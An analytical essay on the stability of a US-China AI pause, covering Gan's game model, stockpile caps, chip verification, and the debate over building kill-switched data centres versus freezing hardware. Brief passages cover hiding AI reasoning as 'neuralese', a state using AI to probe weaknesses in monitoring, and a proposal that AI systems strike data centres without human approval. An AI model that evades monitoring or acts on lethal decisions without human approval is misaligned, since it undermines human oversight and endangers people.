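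Research capacity depends on more than the number of chips, however. Better algorithms and better-run data centres let a country do more research on the same hardware. A freeze on chips alone would therefore considerably slow the pause's loss of stability but not stop it. The freeze would also have to cover secret purchases, and it would fall hardest on the follower, which would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in hardware so that the leader could feel secure.

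### How much weight the dates can bear

The month 18.9 figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence exists on how much a government values survival relative to control of advanced AI, and Gan does not claim to have estimated it. Gan also tests what happens if the numbers change. The game assumes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if both sides cooperate and 40 percent if both race, whereas Gan's simulations of a 36-month pause give 2.3 percent and 80 percent.

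Gan finds that when the agreement holds, and for how long, depends on the simulated risks. At the start of the pause, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart, so its threat to respond isn't credible and monitoring can't deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In a version with much lower risk, where a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the beginning but cooperation is worth less. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The response window shrinks in every version, but the agreement can last anywhere from a few days to more than two years.

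The physical inputs also rest on little evidence. The six-month lag, the year to catch up, the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk of catastrophe are all based on figures from the AI Futures Project, whose staff say they spent "the better part of a week" on their proposals. They offer the takeoff and risk figures as concrete examples and say they are highly uncertain about both. Epoch AI provides some support for the lag. It found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and the leading open-weight model on that measure comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. The twelve-month catch-up time has no similar support, because no leader has ever stopped and let a rival catch up.

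Gan also derives only the follower's response to growing compute and fixes the leader's window at 12 months, but a leader that cheats would benefit from more chips as well. If the leader's window shrinks too, and its breakout becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. The original date still holds if the leader has to complete the whole takeoff before its breakout is decisive.

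In the game, inspectors may find a breakout late, but their reports are always true and both governments believe them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, gives reasons to doubt that real inspections would be this reliable. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them and estimates that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. It concludes that outsiders could not fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to hide.

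A breakout on Gan's scale might fit inside such a facility. In the calibration, the follower's own research is equivalent to using 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, or 17,000 H100-equivalents if the leader had been devoting a million to research. Finding a facility of that size could require intrusive inspections. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not any harm a country suffers by exposing its secrets to a rival. If governments value secrecy highly, the true cost could be closer to the doubled figure that rules out an agreement.

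Gan raises the most serious difficulty. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader after a year, yet the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability. Gan's equations imply that the follower would be only about a fifth of the way up the scale when the leader restarted and that the leader would pass it within two months.

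The clock therefore measures the danger of a breakout only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use its better AI against the leader before the leader restarted. Two years of superiority in cyber operations might be valuable enough. A government that cared only about who reached the final milestone would have little to fear from a weaker follower's breakout and more to fear from the leader's, since the leader has the research speed to finish the takeoff in secret. If the leader's breakout were the only one worth deterring, the last workable date would be month 22.8, according to Gan's formula for the leader's window.

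## How would a cap on accumulated chips work?

A cap would limit the growth in chip stockpiles that shortens the response window. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already includes most of what a cap would need, including a unit, a register, inspections and oversight of chip factories, but it does not limit how many chips the United States or China may own. To add a cap, negotiators would need rules for which chips belong to whom, when the count starts, and what happens when chips wear out.

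### Why the cap should count computing power

Suppose an agreement limits each country to 100,000 AI chips. A country with 100,000 H100s could replace them all with chips four times as fast, and later do the same again, without exceeding the limit.

| Stage | Chips owned | H100-equivalents | Days for a run that first took 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90 |
| After the first replacement | 100,000 | 400,000 | 22.5 |
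| After the second replacement | 100,000 | 1,600,000 | 5.6 |

This country ends up as well prepared for a sprint as one that bought 1.5 million more H100s. A cap in H100-equivalents would prevent this, because each new chip would count four times as much toward the cap.

The draft rates chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers is rated 15,824. A chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would get the same rating, so a manufacturer could not lower a chip's rating by designing it for shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory also matters for training, but they think it matters less than speed.

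No single performance rating suits every use of a chip. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the older H200. After adjusting for price, it estimated that Blackwell was about 1.5 times better for training, while for inference its advantage ranged from none to fivefold, depending on the workload. A cap based on training performance would therefore put a looser limit on how many AI agents a country could run, and the number of agents may be the better measure of its research capacity. Negotiators could rate each chip for both uses and count the higher figure. The draft uses a similar method for training runs, taking the larger of two possible counts of operations.

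### Which chips count towards the total

A cap has to count stored chips in full, because their owner could install them as soon as a pause ended. The draft's register would already include them, since it covers any large enough collection of AI chips in one place, used or not.

Chips on order are harder to classify. If the cap covered only installed chips, a country could schedule a large delivery for the day the pause expired. The draft would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, so a cap could count chips against the buyer's limit as soon as they were finished. A limit on production would deal better with chips that have been ordered but not yet made.

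The draft makes each government responsible for the clusters in its own jurisdiction, so if a Chinese company rented American-owned chips in Malaysia, they would count towards Malaysia's total. China or the United States could then expand through third countries without using any of its own allowance. Counting chips by who uses them would close this gap, but it might overstate the danger if the pause collapsed, because the host government could cut off the tenant.

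Military chips may be the hardest to include in the cap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres, even though their rivals would need some assurance about them. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at these sites but still expects them to be monitored. If each side could exempt whatever it called military, the cap would cover only civilian chips.

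### The baseline date

A cap based on what each country owns when the agreement takes effect would reward countries for buying chips beforehand. Barnett expects that some governments might stockpile compute if they saw a prohibition coming. The draft could worsen this by giving parties 120 days after entry into force to find their chips and submit a register. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a country's stock could grow by nearly 60 percent in that time, or by about 35 percent if doubling takes nine months.

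Negotiators could choose a date before the talks became public, but they would then depend on records of past sales, which are incomplete for China because of smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China.

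Those figures imply that China acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. The uncertainty range for smuggled chips spans about 1.3 million, more than the whole legal stock. A baseline taken from official records would put China's stock at about 1.2 million, and adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise it to almost 1.9 million.

China would have a reason to declare smuggled chips if doing so raised its allowance, but the United States would then be rewarding violations of its own export controls. If declaring them brought no benefit, China would have a reason to leave them off the register, where they would be most useful for a breakout. A numerical limit fixed in advance would avoid rewarding purchases or smuggling, but the two governments would have to negotiate the number.

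### Replacing old chips

According to Scher and colleagues, AI chips typically last only a few years, so a cap without a replacement rule would gradually become a ban on chips. The natural rule is to let a country add one H100-equivalent for each one it retires. A country retiring 100,000 H100s could then install 25,000 chips that were each four times as fast.

The rule works only if the old chips are destroyed. Under the draft, broken, surplus and retired chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission. Otherwise a country could report chips as broken, collect replacements, and keep the old ones for repair.

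The draft also comes close to a cap by letting its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The limit would allow the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications", but prevent a stockpile that would shorten the time to superintelligence if a country withdrew.

A production limit eventually limits the stock too, provided that old chips are retired. If factories make 1 million H100-equivalents a year and owners retire each chip after four years, the stock settles at 4 million. If owners kept the old chips working, the stock would reach 8 million after eight years and keep growing. A production limit is therefore a close substitute for a stockpile cap as long as inspectors verify that old chips are destroyed, but it would take years to have its full effect and would not determine how the chips are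 divided between countries.

However, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either country could block a production limit. The draft lets the technical body's director change some other rules, including the training limits, for thirty days in an emergency, but that power does not cover production. A government that was gaining from the growth in chips would have little reason to agree to a limit later. Negotiators who want a cap would do better to write it into the agreement from the start.

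Replacing old chips with newer ones would also free up power and floor space, because newer chips generally do more work for each unit of electricity. Over time, a country that stayed at its cap would accumulate half-empty data centres with power already connected.

### How the draft would find and hold the chips

The draft focuses on "covered chip clusters", which are sets of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast connection, or work together on the same task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in one building. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own enough to be affected.

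Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly because a prohibited training run would be impractically slow on 16 chips. They also thought that smaller clusters would be increasingly hard to find. But the threshold would not stay adequate if algorithms kept improving. They calculate that, at the historical rate of improvement, the cluster size that needs monitoring falls by a factor of three each year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

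Governments would have to bring every covered cluster into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. Governments could encourage this by buying the chips or subsidising the owners' electricity. A register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving chips.

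An appendix estimates how quickly governments would register clusters of each size. Together with the authors' comments on how hard each size is to find, these estimates roughly indicate what a count could achieve.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | When governments would register it | Difficulty of finding it | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Easy | Under 3 hours |
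| 10,000 | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | Becoming difficult | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

The largest sites are the easiest to find because satellites can observe their large land area, high electricity use and heat. Inspectors looking for smaller sites would rely more on sales records, mandatory reports, interviews and whistleblowers. The last row of the table conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster. The first register would probably be incomplete.

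The gaps at the bottom of the table matter less for a cap than for a ban on training. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large facilities, so a register of those sites would give a reasonable total even if it missed many small ones. Inspections for a cap are also less intrusive, because inspectors need only confirm how many chips of each type are present. To enforce a training ban, they have to distinguish training from inference, which might expose commercial or military secrets. The agreement would still need checks on how chips are used to enforce the pause itself.

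### Why the draft is stricter about factories than about chips

A country that complied with a cap could still exceed it quickly after withdrawing if it had enough chip factories. Suppose its cap is 4 million H100-equivalents and its factories could make 8 million a year at full capacity. It could double its stock within six months of withdrawing. A country with the same cap and no factories would depend on imports, which the remaining parties could stop.

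The draft therefore regulates the whole supply chain. Inspectors would monitor the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and would follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly and sale. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, though China's own supply chain is becoming an exception to this concentration. Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold.

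Sales of AI chips between parties to the agreement would normally be approved. Sales of the equipment for making them would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would first consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. The rules differ because imported chips wear out in a few years, while a factory can supply chips for much longer. A particular concern is that a country might join the agreement, build up a supply chain as a member, and then leave.

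Of this equipment, lithography machines offer the strongest point of control. They print the circuit patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet type used for the most advanced processors. It produces about 60 of these a year, each costing $200 million or more, so inspectors could count them far more easily than chips. Another country would also find them very hard to replace. Barnett notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence.

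The case for controlling lithography is that a country without the machines would take longer to rebuild its chip supply. A country with idle factories could replace missing chips within months, and one with the right machines might upgrade a factory in about two years. If it had to develop the machines first, its rivals would have much longer to respond. But stopping new sales would not affect the machines that factories already have, which would keep producing chips for years. It would also preserve the present distribution of chipmaking capacity, including China's disadvantage. A limit on machines would therefore support a cap on chips but could not replace it.

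### How much of the stock inspectors could find

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records would lead to the rest. Its median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, with an 80 percent interval from 0.1 to 1.4 percent, assuming that the project began a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the agreement well. If those assumptions hold, the 98.5 percent figure looks cautious, since the missing 1.5 percent is just above the top of the interval for diversion.

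Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 0.5 percent of that would be 1 million and 1.5 percent would be 3 million. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, diverting 0.5 percent of the world total would take 5 percent of China's stock.

Nobody has tested either estimate against a real inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* estimated that outsiders would be unable to trace about a million chips, or about 5 percent of its total. Governments with access to company records and the power to inspect sites should do better, but getting from 5 percent to 1.5 percent depends on cooperation that no government has yet agreed to.

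Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A rising total therefore makes verification harder. Suppose the two governments can tolerate 100,000 missing H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to account for 99.5 percent of the world's stock if it were 20 million, and 99.95 percent if it were 200 million. If they could find only 98.5 percent, they could meet that limit only while the world had fewer than about 6.7 million, a level it has almost certainly passed already.

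A cap would stop this requirement from tightening, but it would also make older chips matter more. If compute doubles every six months, the chips that existed at the start make up only a sixteenth of the total after two years. Under a cap, they would remain most of the stock until owners replaced them, so inspectors would have more reason to search for them. If inspectors controlled new production, a hidden stock would shrink over time because its owners could not replace chips that failed.

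Sources disagree about how much harm a hidden stock could do. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country using a hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In Gan's analysis, a follower with the equivalent of 1.7 percent of the leader's compute needs only a year to overtake a halted leader. The figures differ mainly because Gan measures the time needed to draw level, largely by copying, while the AI Futures Project measures the time needed to win outright. A government that feared losing the race to superintelligence could therefore tolerate a missing 1.5 percent, but one that feared losing its lead for even a year might not.

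### What delay would cost

All of these counts become harder the longer governments wait. Barnett examines how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, assuming a regime like the one in the Scher draft. Most AI computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. He thinks that once chips have spread among many owners, the spread might be effectively irreversible. Governments could recover more easily from discovering that a rival had put many chips in hidden facilities, though this would take great political will.

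A cap would also accomplish less if it were delayed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. If a developer had already trained a model that could automate AI research, a rival with a copy could make progress on a small number of chips, and a limit on large stockpiles would restrain the rival much less. Barnett considers the creation of such a model almost impossible to reverse, because its owner could not prove to other governments that it had deleted every copy. He considers algorithmic progress equally hard to reverse, and cites estimates of between threefold and 60-fold a year.

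He recommends several measures that governments could take without agreeing to a pause. They could require the next generation of chips to work only if they securely report their location, make companies disclose their stockpiles, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept verification later. These steps would give negotiators a more reliable baseline and cost much less than a cap.

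Barnett concedes that nobody knows how far chips could spread before restraint became impossible, and he sees this uncertainty as a reason to act early. His conclusion also depends on his aim that governments be confident nobody can secretly train a catastrophically dangerous model. A cap meant only to keep two countries' stocks roughly in balance could tolerate a larger counting error, so governments probably have longer to set one. However, each year of growth before the baseline date would raise the level at which they could realistically set it.

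## Should new data centres be built during a pause?

Even under a cap on chips, governments would have to decide what a country may do with the chips it holds. It could store new chips until the pause ended, or install them in new data centres and use them to serve customers in the meantime. If it installed them, it could begin a large training run almost as soon as the pause ended, without first having to build data centres.

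### Why a finished data centre is worth more than chips in boxes

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a country with 1.6 million such chips, like the buyer in the two-year example, would need 2.4 gigawatts, or eight sites the size of Colossus. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the country would still need land, buildings and grid connections.

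Epoch AI estimates how long developers have to wait at different levels of spending, depending on what holds them up.

| What the developer has to wait for | Typical spending | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
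| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Actual build times vary widely. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, will probably take four to five years. Finke's more recent figure of 12 months for a gigawatt site is well below the table's range, but it is for the fastest plan.

Electricity is often the main cause of delay. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies how quickly a site can get power as the critical factor in investment decisions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so its owner should be willing to pay at least double the usual price for power to avoid the delay. A government preparing to sprint might value avoiding that delay far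 more.

These delays matter because the response window is short. In Gan's baseline, it falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to about seven months by month 19. A rival with chips but no data centre to run them in could spend that whole window building a gigawatt site. Halting construction protects much less against a small breakout. The follower's secret programme in Gan's calibration needs about 17,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 25 megawatts at Colossus's rate, and an existing site could probably supply that.

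A ban on new data centres would also not stop owners of existing ones from replacing ageing chips with faster, stockpiled ones. If negotiators set the limit in megawatts, which inspectors can check from outside a site, the computing power it allowed would still rise as chips became more efficient. A limit on clusters therefore works best alongside a stockpile cap.

### The case for building

The AI Futures Project recommends building new data centres during a pause. In its Plan A, governments hold back new algorithms and let companies keep adding chips, so AI improves mainly because models get larger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, defended this choice in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

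One of Kokotajlo's arguments is that safer ways of building AI may be less efficient. Current models do much of their reasoning in written words, called a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of deception. Future developers may find it more efficient to let models reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. Kokotajlo calls the extra compute that a safer method needs a safety tax. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute for the same result, and compute grew fivefold a year, as Plan A assumes for the early 2030s, about 17 months of growth would make up the difference. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would have to accept a tenth of the output or give up the safer method.

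Kokotajlo also suspects that most of the danger comes from changes in how AI works. Nobody has built the systems in question yet, but he thinks a larger version of a familiar model would be only slightly riskier, while a new design could defeat the techniques researchers used to control the old one.

Another argument for building is that data centres are easier to control than algorithms. Governments can guard or dismantle a data centre, but they can't uninvent an algorithm, which can leak in a conversation. Growth in legal compute would also shrink the relative size of any hidden stock. If a covert project began with 0.5 percent of the world's compute (the AI Futures Project's median estimate for China) and the legal stock then grew a hundredfold, the hidden chips would amount to 0.005 percent of it, and openly run projects could stay far ahead. Under a freeze, the hidden share would stay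 near 0.5 percent until the chips wore out. However, the hidden chips could do just as much absolute harm in either case.

More compute would also let companies run more AI systems on safety research and ordinary work. The economic gains might help maintain support for the deal among voters and companies.

### Data centres that the rival can destroy

Plan A accepts that this hardware would make a race much faster if the deal failed. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each government could therefore destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Data centres from before the deal would not be at risk.

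The plan gives governments two ways to do this, one of which is a kill switch. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving coded "continue" messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need the same messages from the United States.

A government might fear that its rival could hack or bypass such a switch, so the plan also relies on location. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy their own chips before the enemy arrived, so neither side would have to fire missiles at the other's home territory. Plan A argues that sites farther from the rival would be more likely to cause a drawn-out fight, or to survive because nobody thought them worth attacking.

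After the destruction, each side would fall back on its cold storage. These reserves would be smaller than the stocks the deal had allowed, and each side's share would reflect the balance before the deal. In the figures Forethought cites, the United States would hold 80 percent of the reserves, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. A breakdown would therefore leave the two governments in a slower race, with roughly their original balance.

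Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier described a regime based on a looser version of the same threat. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They thought that sabotage was already relatively easy and recommended keeping data centres away from cities. Plan A would make sabotage easier still, because governments would agree in advance where the data centres stood and who could shut them down.

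The host countries would need a reason to take part. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign governments with their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place. He thinks several would welcome the money, and the influence they would gain from being able to threaten to destroy the data centres on their soil. But the two great powers would then have to trust the host as well as each other.

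Building enough data centres may be harder than getting consent for them. *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure*, by the consulting firm BCG, reports that companies have announced 3.5 to 4 gigawatts of data centres in Canada, which would take $80 billion to $110 billion of capital before any grid upgrades. At Colossus's power use per chip, 4 gigawatts would power about 2.7 million chips. Even if future chips did ten times as much work for the same power, Canada's announced capacity could hold only 13 percent of the 200 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario for 2029, and Plan A projects that the stock will grow enormously afterwards. China would therefore have to build a power system in Canada as well as data centres.

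### How fast a race would be after a breakdown

Forethought's critique begins with how much hardware Plan A would add. The AI Futures Project expects the world's compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 would multiply compute by roughly 100. A fourth year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2 would multiply it by roughly 100 again, so the world would have about 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030.

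In a race, that compute could speed up the intelligence explosion that many researchers worry about, a loop in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI systems, and so speed up the research. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a 10,000-fold increase would make it about 625 times as fast (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), which Forethought rounds to 600.

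In Gan's model, quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so the same growth in compute produces a smaller speedup. A hundredfold increase makes research 10 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 100 times as fast. The table applies both assumptions to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of the explosion, AI Futures Project's assumption | Length of the explosion, Gan's assumption |
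|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4 days |

The 2040 figures are much less certain than those for 2033. They use the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range for growth after 2033, and the ends of that range give speedups of about 240-fold and 1,600-fold. Both assumptions also extend a simple rule across four orders of magnitude, and some steps, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish, might not get faster with more chips. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a milder example, in which a race that would have taken a year in 2029 takes perhaps a month in 2033. Even a month would leave governments little time to understand what was happening.

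During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also gain enough compute and software to start an intelligence explosion on their own, so each government would have more rivals to watch.

How much the extra hardware matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. If an explosion carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented it, the extra hardware could create a new danger. A government that thinks the risk is moderate should therefore worry most about the hardware a failed deal would leave behind.

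Plan A estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 percent a year, or nearly one in five within three years. Plan A rates this as a greater danger than a covert project, which it gives a chance of around 10 to 20 percent.

The paper uses the 50 percent estimate to argue against a complete halt. Because a deal may not last, it proposes letting AI advance under supervision while the deal holds, so that capable systems can help with safety research. But the same estimate is a reason not to build new data centres. The more likely a deal is to fail, the more it matters how much hardware it leaves behind, unless the threat of destruction works.

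### Whether governments could carry out the threat

A government could prevent a sprint by destroying a rival's data centres only if it noticed the violation before the explosion finished, and Forethought warns that a delay of several days could be too long. The cheating country might compromise the monitoring equipment before it began. Millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could help it search for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Forethought suggests that AI companies everywhere train their models to refuse such work. The country could also keep copying its model weights, the trained parameters of its AI systems, to a safe place, which would give it a head start in rebuilding even if it lost every data centre.

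Under Gan's monitoring formula, with a response window of 15 days, inspectors would need about 0.8 findings a month to deter cheating. That is around 14 times the rate that both governments would pay for, so periodic inspections could not deter cheating at an acceptable cost.

Plan A would rely on constant disclosure instead. Kokotajlo describes companies publishing logs of their research computing as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could see a dangerous project straight away. With monthly visits, a company would know it had a month before the inspectors returned. Live logs would catch a company that was openly pushing the limits, but they would offer less protection against a government that had found a way to falsify them.

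The complying government would then have to act in time. Forethought imagines the cheating country secretly disabling the kill switches, then disrupting its rival's military and flying in troops to defend its own data centres. It proposes banning each country from keeping any military forces near its data centres abroad. More participants would create more problems. If Europe caught up with the leaders, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of China and others within reach of the United States. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's compute alone, and Europe and China could cooperate against the United States.

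Forethought is most concerned that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. In Plan A, the same fear of retaliation would discourage the punishment that is supposed to hold the deal together. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. If China destroys the American data centres, it will lose its own. If it does nothing, both countries keep their data centres and race.

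China would have other reasons to hesitate. The United States would already be ahead and could have copied its latest models to safe locations. China's compute would also fall from more than half of America's under the deal to about a tenth after both sides returned to their reserves.

Kokotajlo agrees that the economic loss from punishment would be significant at the start and would grow as the economy came to depend on AI. A government that weighed only this loss against the loss from disaster would carry out the threat only if doing so reduced the chance of disaster by more than the ratio of the first loss to the second. If it regarded losing its data centres as a tenth as bad as losing control of AI, the reduction would have to exceed 10 percentage points, and if it regarded the loss as half as bad, 50 points. The threat would therefore become less believable as the extra compute made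 it more necessary.

Destroying the data centres alone might not be enough. A country that kept its chip factories could soon replace the lost chips, and one with many robots could quickly build new factories. Plan A therefore puts both countries' factories and robots in special zones that the other side could easily destroy. Forethought argues that destroying these zones would then mean destroying most of the physical economy. It notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying an entire industry.

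Kokotajlo replies that the losses have to be large. If destroying data centres caused only small losses, governments might threaten it over a tariff or a failed trade deal. He wants them to destroy data centres only to prevent something they fear even more, and to settle lesser disputes through diplomacy. He imagines a Chinese company developing a method that lets AI systems learn on the job but weakens existing safety techniques. The research would be public, so other governments would soon object. If Chinese regulators refused to stop it, the United States might respond with tariffs or export controls. It would destroy data centres only if it thought the method was dangerous enough to justify the losses.

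Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat might fail. A new American president, encouraged by real progress in safety, might let companies develop superintelligence. Other governments might be worried, but not enough to ruin their own economies, so they would let it happen and hope for the best. He thinks this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks and criticise the companies' safety arguments.

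This reply works if the race that follows is about as risky as it would have been without the deal. Forethought's arithmetic suggests that the race could be 25 times as fast by 2033. Governments would have had more time to prepare, but much less time to correct a mistake once the race began. The reply is weakest when the risk is moderate, too small to justify destroying an economy but large enough to matter when AI is advancing that quickly.

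Forethought suggests that, as the extra compute grows, highly reliable AI systems should take over the decision from politicians and bomb the data centres of any country that violates the deal, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies. Requiring officials to actively renew the "continue" messages every few days might be a milder solution, because a government that could not decide would let its rival's chips stop. However, a political crisis unrelated to AI could then shut down compliant data centres too.

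### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Under Forethought's alternative, which reverses Plan A, governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but allow AI to improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, the parties could start building again, but they would not have much more compute than at the start until the construction times in Epoch AI's table had passed. Those delays would give governments more time to respond, without anyone having to carry out a threat.

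The risk of a hardware freeze is that algorithms would leak. Under Plan A, a covert project that stole the latest methods would still lack the enormous legal stock of chips. Under a freeze, most of the legal progress would be in the methods themselves, so a covert project could steal much more of it. Forethought proposes better information security. It also proposes that developers favour algorithms that work well only with large amounts of compute, and design chips and software together so that the best software would run badly on other hardware.

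Research on algorithmic progress gives some support to the first of these measures. If the best methods help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a small covert project might gain less from a stolen method than its owners did. But Barnett's count of innovations that needed little compute suggests a hidden group could still make some advances of its own. It would also have years to adapt whatever it stole to its own chips.

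A freeze would also make it harder for companies to keep AI reasoning readable, because they would have no new compute to offset the safety tax. Forethought accepts that this is a serious drawback, but replies that people will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe, since a permanent ban would leave a powerful method available to anyone who broke it. Researchers could begin with less capable, easily understood AI systems and use them to help study the harder designs.

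Forethought recommends starting with software, mainly because this keeps more options open, though it is unsure which approach is safer overall. Governments do not yet know whether they could detect violations in hours, eliminate covert projects, or trust each other to carry out the destruction. Governments that began with software could start building data centres if they found that they couldn't make the new designs safe, though this would take time. If they began with hardware and found that the threat of destruction didn't work, they would have to dismantle valuable data centres and factories, which the owners would resist.

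Kokotajlo claims the opposite, that building data centres is easier to reverse than improving algorithms, because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. If companies kept improving their methods, AI systems would become permanently more capable, and harder to stop if they began to improve themselves.

The two arguments are about different kinds of reversal. Governments could physically remove hardware easily, but doing so would be politically difficult. They cannot remove algorithms, but they can slow companies' adoption of new ones. Forethought's argument is stronger while nobody has tested the monitoring or the kill switches, because every new data centre adds to a danger governments don't yet know how to control. Kokotajlo's is stronger if regulators cannot tell harmless improvements from dangerous ones, because a software-led plan would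 require them to make that judgement repeatedly, and a single mistake could be permanent.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Kokotajlo called Forethought's alternative "very reasonable" and said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more algorithmic progress. Governments could also build in stages, adding data centres only after testing their ability to shut down the existing ones. A test on a few small sites would show whether the shutdown codes worked and how quickly officials could decide, but only a real breakdown would show whether a government would give up much of its economy.

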